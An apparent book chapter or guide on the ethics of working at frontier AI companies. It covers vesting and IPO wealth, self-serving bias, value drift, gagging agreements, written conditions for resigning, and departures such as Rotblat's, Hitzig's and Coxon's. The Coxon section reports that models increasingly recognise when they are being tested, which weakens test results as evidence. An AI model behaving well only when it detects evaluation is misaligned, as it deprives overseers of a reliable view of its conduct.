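Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to buy them. A new employee's grant vests, or becomes their own, over several years. According to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, start-ups have long released nothing in the first year and then 25% of the grant at once. AI companies have shortened this initial wait, known as a cliff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and that xAI made a similar change that summer. Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was abolishing the cliff. The stated aim was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares, but the change also makes it cheaper to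 resign in the third month.

Suppose an engineer joins with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years, after a one-year cliff. The table shows what happens if she leaves on her first anniversary.

| Share price since she joined | Value she keeps | Value she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Unchanged | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Tripled | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |

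If she then works for a nonprofit that pays $150,000 a year less in salary, the next three years cost her another $450,000.

The shares she gives up are pay for work she hasn't done yet, so leaving doesn't make her poorer than she was. But if the share price has tripled, $125,000 in shares vests for each month she puts off the decision. 80,000 Hours reports that some people don't leave as soon as they think they should, which is why people call such pay "golden handcuffs".

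Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the public argument about extinction in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had worked there for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by talking up Anthropic's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made it easier to give up the Anthropic shares.

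### When the shares can be sold

Vested shares, by contrast, make it easier to leave, because someone who can sell them may never need a salary again. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) estimates that the company's 5,300 employees held $232 billion in shares at the offer price, or about $44 million each. Early hires pull that average up. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million and nearly 600 held more than $100 million.

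Few employees left Anthropic before its IPO. Andrew Benson, a commentator quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, said that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. But turnover would also be low if they simply believed in the work. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asks whether they will leave now. A wave of departures once the shares become easy to sell would suggest that money had been keeping people there.

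Most of this wealth is still on paper. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company's results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* notes that the first stage of this schedule covers both current and former employees, so resigning doesn't by itself prevent someone from selling vested shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that after the two early windows, most employees must fix the number, price and date of any sale at least 30 days ahead, and many of them 60 days ahead.

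Until employees sell their shares, their wealth moves with the company's share price. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), at $88.30 on the second. An employee who held $10 million in shares at the first close had lost about $900,000 on paper by the second. An employee who discovers a serious safety problem therefore has a financial reason to hope it stays private. The rule about scheduling sales prevents her from profiting by selling first, but it also means she still owns the shares while she decides whether to speak.

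Employees who plan to donate their shares also have a financial reason to stay. For staff hired before 17 May 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for each one they pledge to charity, up to half of their vested shares. For later hires, it adds one share for each one pledged, up to a quarter. An early employee who gives up $100,000 of unvested shares that she meant to donate may cost her charity $400,000. She could stay too long because of this, even if she is right that she isn't staying for her own benefit.

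She could avoid much of the conflict by refusing the shares. Carlsmith considered this when he joined Anthropic but decided to accept them, though he may give them up later. He wanted the money partly for donations and partly for his own security, freedom and family. He tries to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave, and could bear a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares and his other AI shares. This protects his ability to resign more than his judgement, because a person who can afford to lose $5 million would still rather keep it.

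Carlsmith also sees a problem with expecting only safety staff to refuse equity. Equity is a large part of their pay, so refusing it would mean a big pay cut and would make capabilities jobs more attractive to anyone undecided between safety and capabilities work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash.

### Whether pay changes what people believe

Another Anthropic employee, discussing Carlsmith's decision, said that his own equity hardly affected what he argued for inside the company, and that he may never have thought about it when making those arguments. A critic replied that people can't observe everything that influences them. Experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to reach conclusions that suit one's own interests, support the critic.

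In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave participants the papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. Each participant played one side, privately guessed what a judge would award, and then tried to agree on a settlement with an opponent. An accurate guess earned a small bonus, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Among those who knew their side before they read the papers, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average $18,555 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their side only after reading, the gap was $6,936 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how participants read the same evidence.

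Expertise doesn't prevent this. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study of 139 professional auditors who judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Some imagined that the company that produced the accounts had hired them, and the rest imagined working for another firm that did business with it. The first group was 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though the client was imaginary.

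In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied debaters at international competitions, which assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and grew more confident in its case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

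None of these experiments involved AI staff. The debaters were assigned their positions at random, while AI staff choose their employers. If staff are more optimistic than outsiders, that may be because optimists are more likely to apply. The participants also worked for only about an hour, with little at stake. A career at a frontier company lasts years and can make a person rich, and people rarely get feedback that would correct a wrong estimate of the risk from AI. These differences suggest that the bias could be stronger among AI staff, but nobody has measured it.

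Pay doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing the danger, since Hubinger gave his high estimate of it while working for Anthropic. Pay is more likely to distort employees' judgment of whether their own company reduces the danger. An employee who believes it does can be as frightened of AI as Rogero and still keep the job. Outsiders have interests too, and someone paid by donors worried about AI would find it awkward to conclude that the worry was exaggerated.

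Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to cure it. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff told some participants in the lawsuit game about it beforehand. These participants expected their opponents to be biased but remained just as biased themselves. When participants instead listed the weaknesses of their own case, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. An employee can do something similar by writing the best case for her resignation and asking a friend who would like her to resign whether she has left anything out.

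### Value drift

Value drift is a change in a person's beliefs or priorities caused by their surroundings or incentives rather than by good reasons. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at frontier companies for this reason. The organisation thinks employees are unlikely to reverse their views completely, since the leading companies are themselves at least somewhat worried about the risks of AI. But a new employee who correctly believes her company takes those risks too lightly may come to do the same.

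The psychologist Albert Bandura described several ways in which people stop applying their own moral standards without giving them up. One is to compare themselves only with someone worse, as Anthropic staff could do by judging their company only against xAI. Another is to use words that hide the harm. An employee may say "improving the model" for work she would have called "making it more dangerous" before she joined. Each person's responsibility also seems smaller when thousands of people share a project, although Glover's example of the bandits shows why it shouldn't.

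Colleagues can also confirm one another's fears. If they all believe that a rival would be far more reckless, few will ask how they know. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but that he had sometimes noticed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

Carlsmith took this danger seriously. He had published many of his main views about AI before he joined, so he and others can see how they change, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. But he refused to promise that nothing he learned would move his views closer to his colleagues'. They might be right, and he didn't think he had strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions.

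He is right that a promise never to change one's mind would be a poor defence against bias. Someone inside the company sees unpublished results and learns how it really makes decisions, which could give her good reasons to feel reassured. How much she should trust that feeling depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose she thought there was a 20% chance that a year inside would reassure her for good reasons, and a 30% chance that it would reassure her for bad ones. If she does feel reassured a year later, the chance that the reasons are bad is 30/(20 + 30), or 60%. She shouldn't ignore her new view, but she needs to examine it before acting on it.

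One way to tell whether she has learned something or drifted is to look for what changed her mind. If she can name a test result or a decision that would also persuade an independent researcher, she has probably learned something. If she can point only to a year with pleasant, intelligent colleagues, she has probably drifted. Confidential evidence is harder to check this way, but she can still ask whether she has also learned anything secret that made her more worried, since a year of looking honestly would probably turn up both reassuring and worrying evidence.

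### Whether staff can speak

Employees may judge their company correctly and still be unable to tell anyone after they leave. Willison (2024) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left OpenAI and risked losing almost $2 million.

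This was worse than golden handcuffs, because it threatened shares that people had already earned. It also misled the public, who couldn't tell whether a former employee kept quiet out of satisfaction or fear. OpenAI stopped the practice in May 2024, after a public outcry. It released most former staff from the agreements, but kept those in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

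According to the forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic also put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after people criticised OpenAI. Severance agreements usually offer departing employees extra money, so refusing to sign costs less than it did at OpenAI. A critic who publicised the clauses said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. Carlsmith says the company has stopped using such agreements and no longer enforces the old ones, though he thinks it was wrong to have them.

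Staff must still keep company information confidential, except where whistleblower laws protect disclosure. Coxon's interviews after his resignation suggest that people who leave Anthropic can criticise the industry openly, but other employees' contracts may differ from his, and he had no vested Anthropic shares to lose. 80,000 Hours warns that a company could still pressure former staff. An applicant can ask to see the standard exit and severance agreements before accepting an offer. She should check whether they restrict criticism, whether any payment depends on silence, and whether she may disclose the terms.

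Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined. He needs Anthropic's approval for public writing about his own work there, such as the document that describes Claude's character. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. If he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

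These terms are generous, but they leave the company in control of the subject Carlsmith will know best. They also can't remove milder pressures, as he acknowledges. He will be busy, he may not want to embarrass his colleagues, and readers may treat his opinions as the company's. He was already a well-known writer when he made this arrangement, so a junior engineer may have less bargaining power. She can still ask for the same terms, and she will learn something about the company from its answer.

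Leaving for a job in oversight can also be difficult, because governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who used to work for a company they oversee, especially if that person still owns its shares. An employee who hopes to make this move should plan to sell any shares they hold.

### Who is suited to the job

80,000 Hours thinks a person is a better fit for a frontier AI company if they:

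- understand the risks from AI very well
- question the effects of their own work and think for themselves
- can follow strict security practices
- are ready, financially and psychologically, to leave
- have good social skills, if the job does good mainly by persuading others
- are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, and change their beliefs when they hear good arguments.

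It also recommends precautions for people who take the job. They should stay in close contact with others who work on reducing catastrophic risks, and researchers may be able to spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. They should keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. They should also keep savings and regularly ask themselves whether they could still leave. At work, they should raise the most important problems and let smaller ones go. 80,000 Hours guesses that criticism is far more persuasive from someone who does the job very well. This is awkward for people in capabilities roles, who have to earn influence by doing more of the work they are worried about.

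The organisation based its guide on surveys of people it considers experts, and it offers no evidence that employees with these traits make better decisions. Some of the traits are also hard to judge in oneself. Nearly everyone likes to think they resist social pressure, and the people in the lawsuit game expected the other side to be the biased one. An applicant can learn more from facts, such as how many months she could live on her savings and when she last told a manager something unwelcome. If she has never left a job or a group on principle, she doesn't know how she would behave, and should rely more on conditions for leaving that she wrote in advance.

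### Whether need excuses

Some people are much less free to leave. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses or quits a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Besides losing income, such a worker may have to take their children out of school or return to a dangerous country. Others support sick relatives, or live where few employers need their skills.

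An employee may be right to stay if her work adds only a tiny risk and her family would otherwise lose its home, as George might have been if his laboratory had done something less terrible. If the harm is large, her need can only reduce her blame for staying.

Few people hired by frontier AI companies can excuse their work for long by saying they need the job. An engineer OpenAI wants to hire can usually find well-paid work at an ordinary software company, so refusing would leave her less rich but not poor. After the listing, hardly anyone who has worked at Anthropic for a long time can say they need the salary. Cleaners and canteen workers employed by a contractor may have no shares and little choice, but they hardly need the excuse. The main exception is people whose visas depend on the job, because owning valuable shares doesn't give them the right to stay in the country.

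People can also create the need themselves. Anthropic staff may be able to borrow against their new shares to buy houses in San Francisco, where a typical home sold for $1.7 million in October 2026. If an employee does this and later can't afford to resign, her excuse is weaker than that of someone whose child fell ill, because she knew about the risk when she signed the loan.

A good excuse for staying usually lasts only as long as it takes to find another way to make a living. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer has a reason to stay while she looks for a new sponsor. If she has turned down two suitable offers because they came with fewer shares, she is no longer staying because of her visa.

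## Signs that the situation has changed

A leaving condition is an event or finding, written down in advance, that would lead a person to change role or resign. The engineer whose visa depends on her employer turned down two suitable offers over shares. If she had written "I will accept the first sponsor who pays enough for us to live on", she would have seen that refusing them broke her own rule.

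### Why to write the conditions early

Suppose a security engineer spends 90% of her time protecting model weights, and every quarter her manager moves another five percentage points of her time to product work. After two years, she spends half her time on the work she joined to do. If she compares each quarter with the one before, she never sees a change worth resigning over. If she had written on her first day that she would change teams or leave once the share fell below 60%, she would have known to act in the seventh quarter.

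Agreeing to a small step can also make a larger one easier to accept. In an experiment that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966, 17% of Californian householders agreed to have a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawn, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Later studies have usually found much smaller effects, and displaying a lawn sign is very different from pursuing a career. But an engineer who has already helped with one rushed release will probably find it harder to refuse the second.

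Her standard may shift as her job changes. By the time she spends half her week on product work, she may know colleagues who spend all of theirs on it, and half will seem respectable by comparison. A written condition records what she thought before she had those colleagues, a salary to lose and two years of work to justify.

The drawback is that she writes the conditions when she knows least about the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith declined to rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views, and a rigid list could leave no room for such learning. She can allow for it by having some conditions trigger a review with a named friend instead of an automatic resignation. She can also revise the list before a condition is met. If she wants to loosen a condition the week after it is met, the friend should ask what she has learned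 that would have persuaded her a month earlier.

The easiest way to draft a condition is to describe what would show that the reason for taking the job is false. Someone who joins a testing team because it can delay dangerous releases might write "the team objects to two releases in a year, and both go ahead unchanged".

### Conditions for the role, the company, the world and the person

A usable condition specifies something the employee will be able to observe, how much of it is too much, and what she will do in response. The examples below are invented.

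| What has changed | Usable condition | Too vague to use |
|---|---|---|
| The role | For two quarters running, I spend over half my time on work that mainly makes models more capable. I ask for a transfer, and resign if I don't get one within three months. | I drift away from safety. |
| The company | The company releases a model that failed a test which, under its own safety framework, should have stopped the release. I resign within a month. | Leadership stops caring about safety. |
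| The world | Three rival companies join a slowdown that outsiders can verify, and my employer hasn't joined after 90 days. I resign. | AI becomes too dangerous. |
| The person | Twice in one year, the company stops me from publishing an opinion that reveals nothing confidential. I resign. | I no longer feel like myself here. |

The role is the easiest of the four to monitor, because the employee's calendar shows how she spends her time. Classifying the work is harder, since a manager can describe almost any task as safety work. The employee should decide what each project's main effect is before she adds up the hours.

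A company's ignored warnings are harder to count than its broken commitments. Most warnings turn out to be wrong or minor, and a company that acted on all of them would never release anything. An employee can keep a list of the warnings she considered serious, with the date of each and the company's response. Without one, she will mostly remember the warnings that match how she currently feels about the company.

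If models come close to a dangerous threshold, such as being able to improve themselves without human help, an employee who makes them more capable has a stronger reason to stop, while one who tests them for deception has a stronger reason to stay. Safety researchers therefore need a different kind of limit, because otherwise every increase in danger becomes another reason to stay. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so when necessary. A reader asked him what conditions would make that a good idea. An employee who shares his view should have an answer, because without some idea of those conditions she can't tell whether her company should already have dropped out.

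The last row follows Carlsmith's own condition that he can do roughly the public writing he wants. He chose something he cares about and can observe. But "roughly" is loose, and a busy person may come to want to write less. He could firm up the condition by writing down how many essays he expects to publish in a year. Self-censorship is harder to detect than a veto. An employee can test for it by writing a frank private note every few months on what the company is getting wrong, then checking how much of it she has told a manager.

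### How much a broken commitment should lower trust

Few signs are conclusive on their own, so an employee needs a way to combine them. Suppose she is 70% confident that her company can be trusted to keep its word on safety, and then it breaks a commitment. Suppose she also estimates that, in a given year, 10% of trustworthy companies would break such a commitment, through error or in an emergency, and 30% of untrustworthy companies would.

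Imagine 1,000 companies that look like hers. On her estimate 700 are trustworthy, and 70 of those break the commitment. The other 300 are not, and 90 of those break it. That makes 160 companies with a breach, of which 70 are trustworthy, so her trust should fall to

70 / (70 + 90) ≈ 44%

If a second, independent breach follows, 7 of the 70 and 27 of the 90 remain, so her trust should fall to 7/34, or about 21%. Only the threefold ratio between the two rates matters, so rates of 1% and 3% would give the same result.

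A year without a breach is also evidence, though weaker. Of the 1,000 companies, 630 trustworthy and 210 untrustworthy ones would go the year without a breach, so her trust should rise from 70% to 75%. Keeping an expensive promise is stronger evidence. If a trustworthy company is twice as likely as an untrustworthy one to keep it, an employee whose trust had fallen to 44% should raise it to about 61%.

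A second breach should count fully as new evidence about a company only if it is independent of the first. If a company shortens its safety tests and then publishes a thin report on them, the report is mostly a result of the shortened tests and adds little evidence about the company. If a different group of managers also withholds computing power they had promised to a safety team, an employee has learned something new.

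People can also disagree about whether a company has broken a commitment, as they do about whether Anthropic broke one not to push the frontier. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders led early investors and staff to expect only "second-best" models, and the company then released Claude 3 Opus without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Carlsmith agrees that there is some evidence that investors were given this impression, and that a broken commitment here would count against expecting Anthropic to keep others. But he distinguishes breaking a promise from being truly reluctant to do something and later doing it, and he thinks Anthropic had earlier made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier. An employee who sees a broken promise might use the ratio of three. One who agrees with Carlsmith might use 1.5, which would lower her trust only from 70% to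 61%. She should also decide beforehand how to treat a commitment that the company withdraws openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

How low her trust in the company can go depends on her job. The earlier figures were for a security engineer, whose work reduces risk directly, and a salesperson, whose work only helps the company grow. Suppose each unit of growth reduces risk by 1 in 10 million if the company is trustworthy and increases it by 2 in 10 million if it isn't.

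| Trust in the company | Salesperson's effect on risk, per 10 million | Engineer's effect on risk, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Removes 0.2 | Removes 5.1 |
| 44%, after one breach | Adds 1.4 | Removes 4.3 |
| 21%, after two breaches | Adds 2.8 | Removes 3.6 |

One breach is enough to make the salesperson's job harmful, but the engineer's job does not become harmful even after both breaches. The engineer's case is different if the company broke a commitment about security, because it may then also be wasting her work.

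### Rotblat and the reason that disappeared

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb programme. He asked for permission to go and left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve.

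Rotblat's reason for joining implied a condition for leaving, and he left soon after he learned that it had been met. Most of his colleagues stayed. According to Rotblat, some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Saving American lives may have been a good reason to stay, but a scientist who had joined because of Germany should at least have noticed that he was now working for a different purpose.

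Many people at frontier AI companies give a reason like Rotblat's, that a less careful rival will build superintelligence if they don't. Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but the AI companies' rivals are plainly still building. Employees may never get news as clear as his, because a company can't easily prove that it has stopped. That makes it more important for them to write down what evidence would change their minds, such as a treaty with inspections or a rival's verified decision to cap its training runs. A person who can't think of any such evidence is no longer relying on a claim about rivals.

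Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb. If his example supports leaving, it is because he stopped taking part once his justification was gone, and a strict consequentialist may find that less persuasive than others do.

### OpenAI in 2024, and two departures in February 2026

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that the company had put products ahead of safety. Of these signs about the company, the one about computing power is the most usable, because OpenAI had promised a figure and Leike could compare it with what his team received. He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he evidently didn't object to frontier companies in general. Sutskever left at the same time and made no such criticism.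 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. No single event could confirm that worry, and someone who shared it would need something like the trust calculation.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes from her essay explaining why. She had joined to help the company get ahead of the problems AI would create, but slowly came to think that it had stopped asking the questions she wanted to help answer, and the advertising confirmed this for her. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she argued that advertising built on this archive could manipulate them in ways nobody knows how to prevent. Scripps News adds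 that she feared a chatbot designed to hold people's attention would make them feel more dependent on it.

Hitzig's case suggests that a gradual suspicion and a sudden event are most useful as signs when they occur together. She might have seen a change in how the company earns money as ordinary business if she hadn't already been suspicious, and she might have gone on suspecting for years if the change hadn't happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a last resort in 2024, so a colleague could have written down its introduction as a condition for leaving well before it happened. Altman says that advertising pays for free access. Hitzig warned that the adverts could manipulate people, but she didn't claim to have proof that they already were. Someone less sure than she was could have set a narrower condition, such as leaving once the company let advertisers use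 what people say about their health.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same week for different reasons, though news reports treated the two departures as a pair. In his published letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had deployed. He thought the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and he hoped to study poetry. He also wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most.

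Sharma named no decision that had crossed a line. He had described the pressures in two internal documents but couldn't share them because of confidentiality agreements. The letter is therefore weak evidence for anyone else. If an untrustworthy company is 1.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to produce such a letter, it should lower a colleague's confidence that the company is trustworthy from 70% to about 66%. A colleague who could read the two documents was in a much better position to judge than the public. Sharma may still have had good reasons of his own to leave, since a person may leave a permissible job simply to do something else with their life.

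### Coxon leaves, Hubinger and Marks stay

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he found the company's safety efforts sincere but concluded that no company can responsibly build artificial general intelligence without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

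Mills reports that he reached his breaking point because models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved and the companies were under pressure to win. He wasn't reacting to a broken promise. He said that models recognising when they are being tested was now a daily part of the work. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Mills hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners, but he expected any company in a race to do so eventually.

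Coxon accused both his employers of acting irresponsibly, yet he praised Anthropic's sincerity. These views are consistent only if he thinks joining the race is itself irresponsible. His posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives at length in Turkish, support that reading. He called it an arrogant gamble for a private company to start the final stage of the race, and thought anyone who does so should be extraordinarily sure that there is no better course. He asked other researchers whether they would want to start a reinforcement learning run on a superintelligent model without a rigorous understanding of its mind. That question would make a good test for when to leave, provided the researcher writes down what would count as superintelligent and as rigorous.

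Two Anthropic safety researchers then publicly backed Coxon's account of the danger. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team and wrote in a personal capacity, thinks developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align their systems. Marks also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees are more concerned.

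The difference between the men lies partly in how they judged a single argument, as Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and partly in their jobs, which Stanciuc leaves out. Coxon decided that the threat from rivals wasn't a good enough reason to keep working, and Hubinger decided that it was. Coxon's work made models more capable, so he could defend it only by defending Anthropic's place in the race. Hubinger and Marks study how models go wrong. In *evhub's shortform*, Hubinger says a core responsibility of his Alignment Stress-Testing team is to find places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake. A person can think that Anthropic is gambling with everyone's lives and still want somebody to do that job, so all three may have made the right choice.

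Hubinger and Coxon may disagree about timing. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger worries about future AI that becomes far more capable by repeatedly improving itself. Coxon expects the trouble soon, and said things could be out of control by the end of 2027. A safety researcher has time to find methods that work if the danger is several years off, but may do more good by trying to stop the race if it is one year off.

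They may also disagree about whether companies can coordinate. Coxon was optimistic that they could, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies on the pace of development more realistic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also said preventing a global race might take a costly step, such as a temporary ban on some capability advances. Someone who shares his optimism gives up less by leaving, because a public warning might help bring about an agreement, while someone who expects no agreement will put more weight on the safety research that only staff can do.

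More than 100 million people saw Coxon's warning overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But some of its force came from Hubinger and Marks, whose agreement made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disappointed former employee. They could give that support only because they were still at the company and willing to speak.

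Their agreement in public is also a reason to think that they pass the last of the four tests, since they can evidently say what they believe. They would still need conditions of the other kinds. Given Hubinger's stated views, one could be that Anthropic starts to train a model it expects to improve itself while his team still thinks there is no plan for aligning the result. Another could depend on how often the company corrects the serious mistakes his team reports. If it has corrected eight out of ten, he has good evidence that his presence matters, whereas one out of ten would be good evidence that it doesn't.

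### After Coxon

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 launches. In an explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft safe or stopping nuclear reactors from melting down. He thinks frontier companies now need that kind of expertise and several layers of backup, so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

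Robinson thought that OpenAI's models had become far more dangerous within six months and that the company's habits had not kept up, and he treated that gap as decisive. An employee who looks only for deterioration would miss it, because the company's practices could stay the same or even improve a little and still be less adequate each month. A condition meant to detect the gap has to mention both the danger and the company's practices, for example "the company reaches its highest risk level for cyberattacks and, three months later, still has nobody in charge of safety who has run a hazardous facility".

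His case also shows that people can reach this conclusion without expecting extinction. Mowshowitz says Robinson isn't very worried about it. Mowshowitz himself thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be too weak for superintelligence. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism substantial and correct. He has stayed, so he and Robinson seem to disagree mainly about whether to fix the problem from inside.

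In the same period OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the company gave each of them a different, weak reason in simultaneous meetings, and later cited a larger breach of trust that it wouldn't specify. The Wall Street Journal has traced the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. A colleague deciding whether to stay would find this sign hard to interpret, because almost any company will dismiss people who leak its secrets, but one that wanted to silence its critics could use a leak as a pretext. She should trust the company somewhat less and ask people who know what happened. The sign would be clearer if the company punished someone for raising a safety problem through a channel it had told staff to use.

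### Signs that a refused job has become acceptable

People who turn down a job can also stick to their answer after the reasons for it have gone, especially if their friends all agree with them. They can guard against this by writing down the conditions under which they would join. Under Rogero's test, the condition is a believable stopping rule that the company obeys. Coxon's reasons imply that he should reconsider if there is effective government intervention or a joint slowdown.

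A binding limit on the whole industry would change the effect of an employee's work. If the law capped how fast every company could advance, a salesperson's revenue would mostly affect which company was ahead, and the harm from her job might be close to zero.

The effect on research jobs would depend on what the limit measured. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved and proposed using this to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A limit based on perplexity would cover the work of a pretraining researcher who finds a way to train with less computing power, whereas a limit on computing power would make her discovery more valuable as a way around the rule. But a perplexity limit could miss much of the progress from reinforcement learning, so someone who had refused a reinforcement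 learning job because it would accelerate AI progress would have little reason to change her mind.

Who can enforce the limit also matters. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. Under it, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans, submit to independent evaluation or report incidents. Wiblin understands why Anthropic doesn't want to give wide discretion to the Trump administration, with which it has had bitter fights. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that one official's inaction couldn't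 block every case.

After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states, and Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the matter better. Someone who refuses to work at Anthropic because a private company decides how much risk everyone must bear should not count a law like the draft as meeting her condition, since in practice the company would still decide until the danger was imminent. "The government regulates AI properly" is too vague a condition. A usable one would be that a public body can stop a training run before that point, based on evidence from its own experts. For a policy employee already at Anthropic, the draft is also evidence about the company, and she can check who may halt training under the rewritten version.

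Outside inspection is the other main sign in favour of joining. OpenAI has begun to admit evaluators, whom Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*. How much this should raise an applicant's trust depends on what the inspectors have done. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a company is trustworthy. A company can easily announce that it will admit inspectors, and if a trustworthy company is only 1.2 times as likely as an untrustworthy one to do so, the announcement should raise her estimate to 34%. If the inspectors then publish a finding that embarrasses the company, and it delays a release because of the finding, she might think this four times as likely at a trustworthy company. That alone would raise her estimate from 30% to 63%.

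Even 63% wouldn't be enough for the salesperson in the earlier example, who needed about 67% before her work did more good than harm. It would be enough for someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, whose work may have done more good than harm even without the inspectors. Anyone who accepts a job because of a new rule or inspection regime should put its repeal first on her list of conditions for leaving, since a later government or chief executive could end it while she still has unvested shares.

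## Objecting, reporting and resigning

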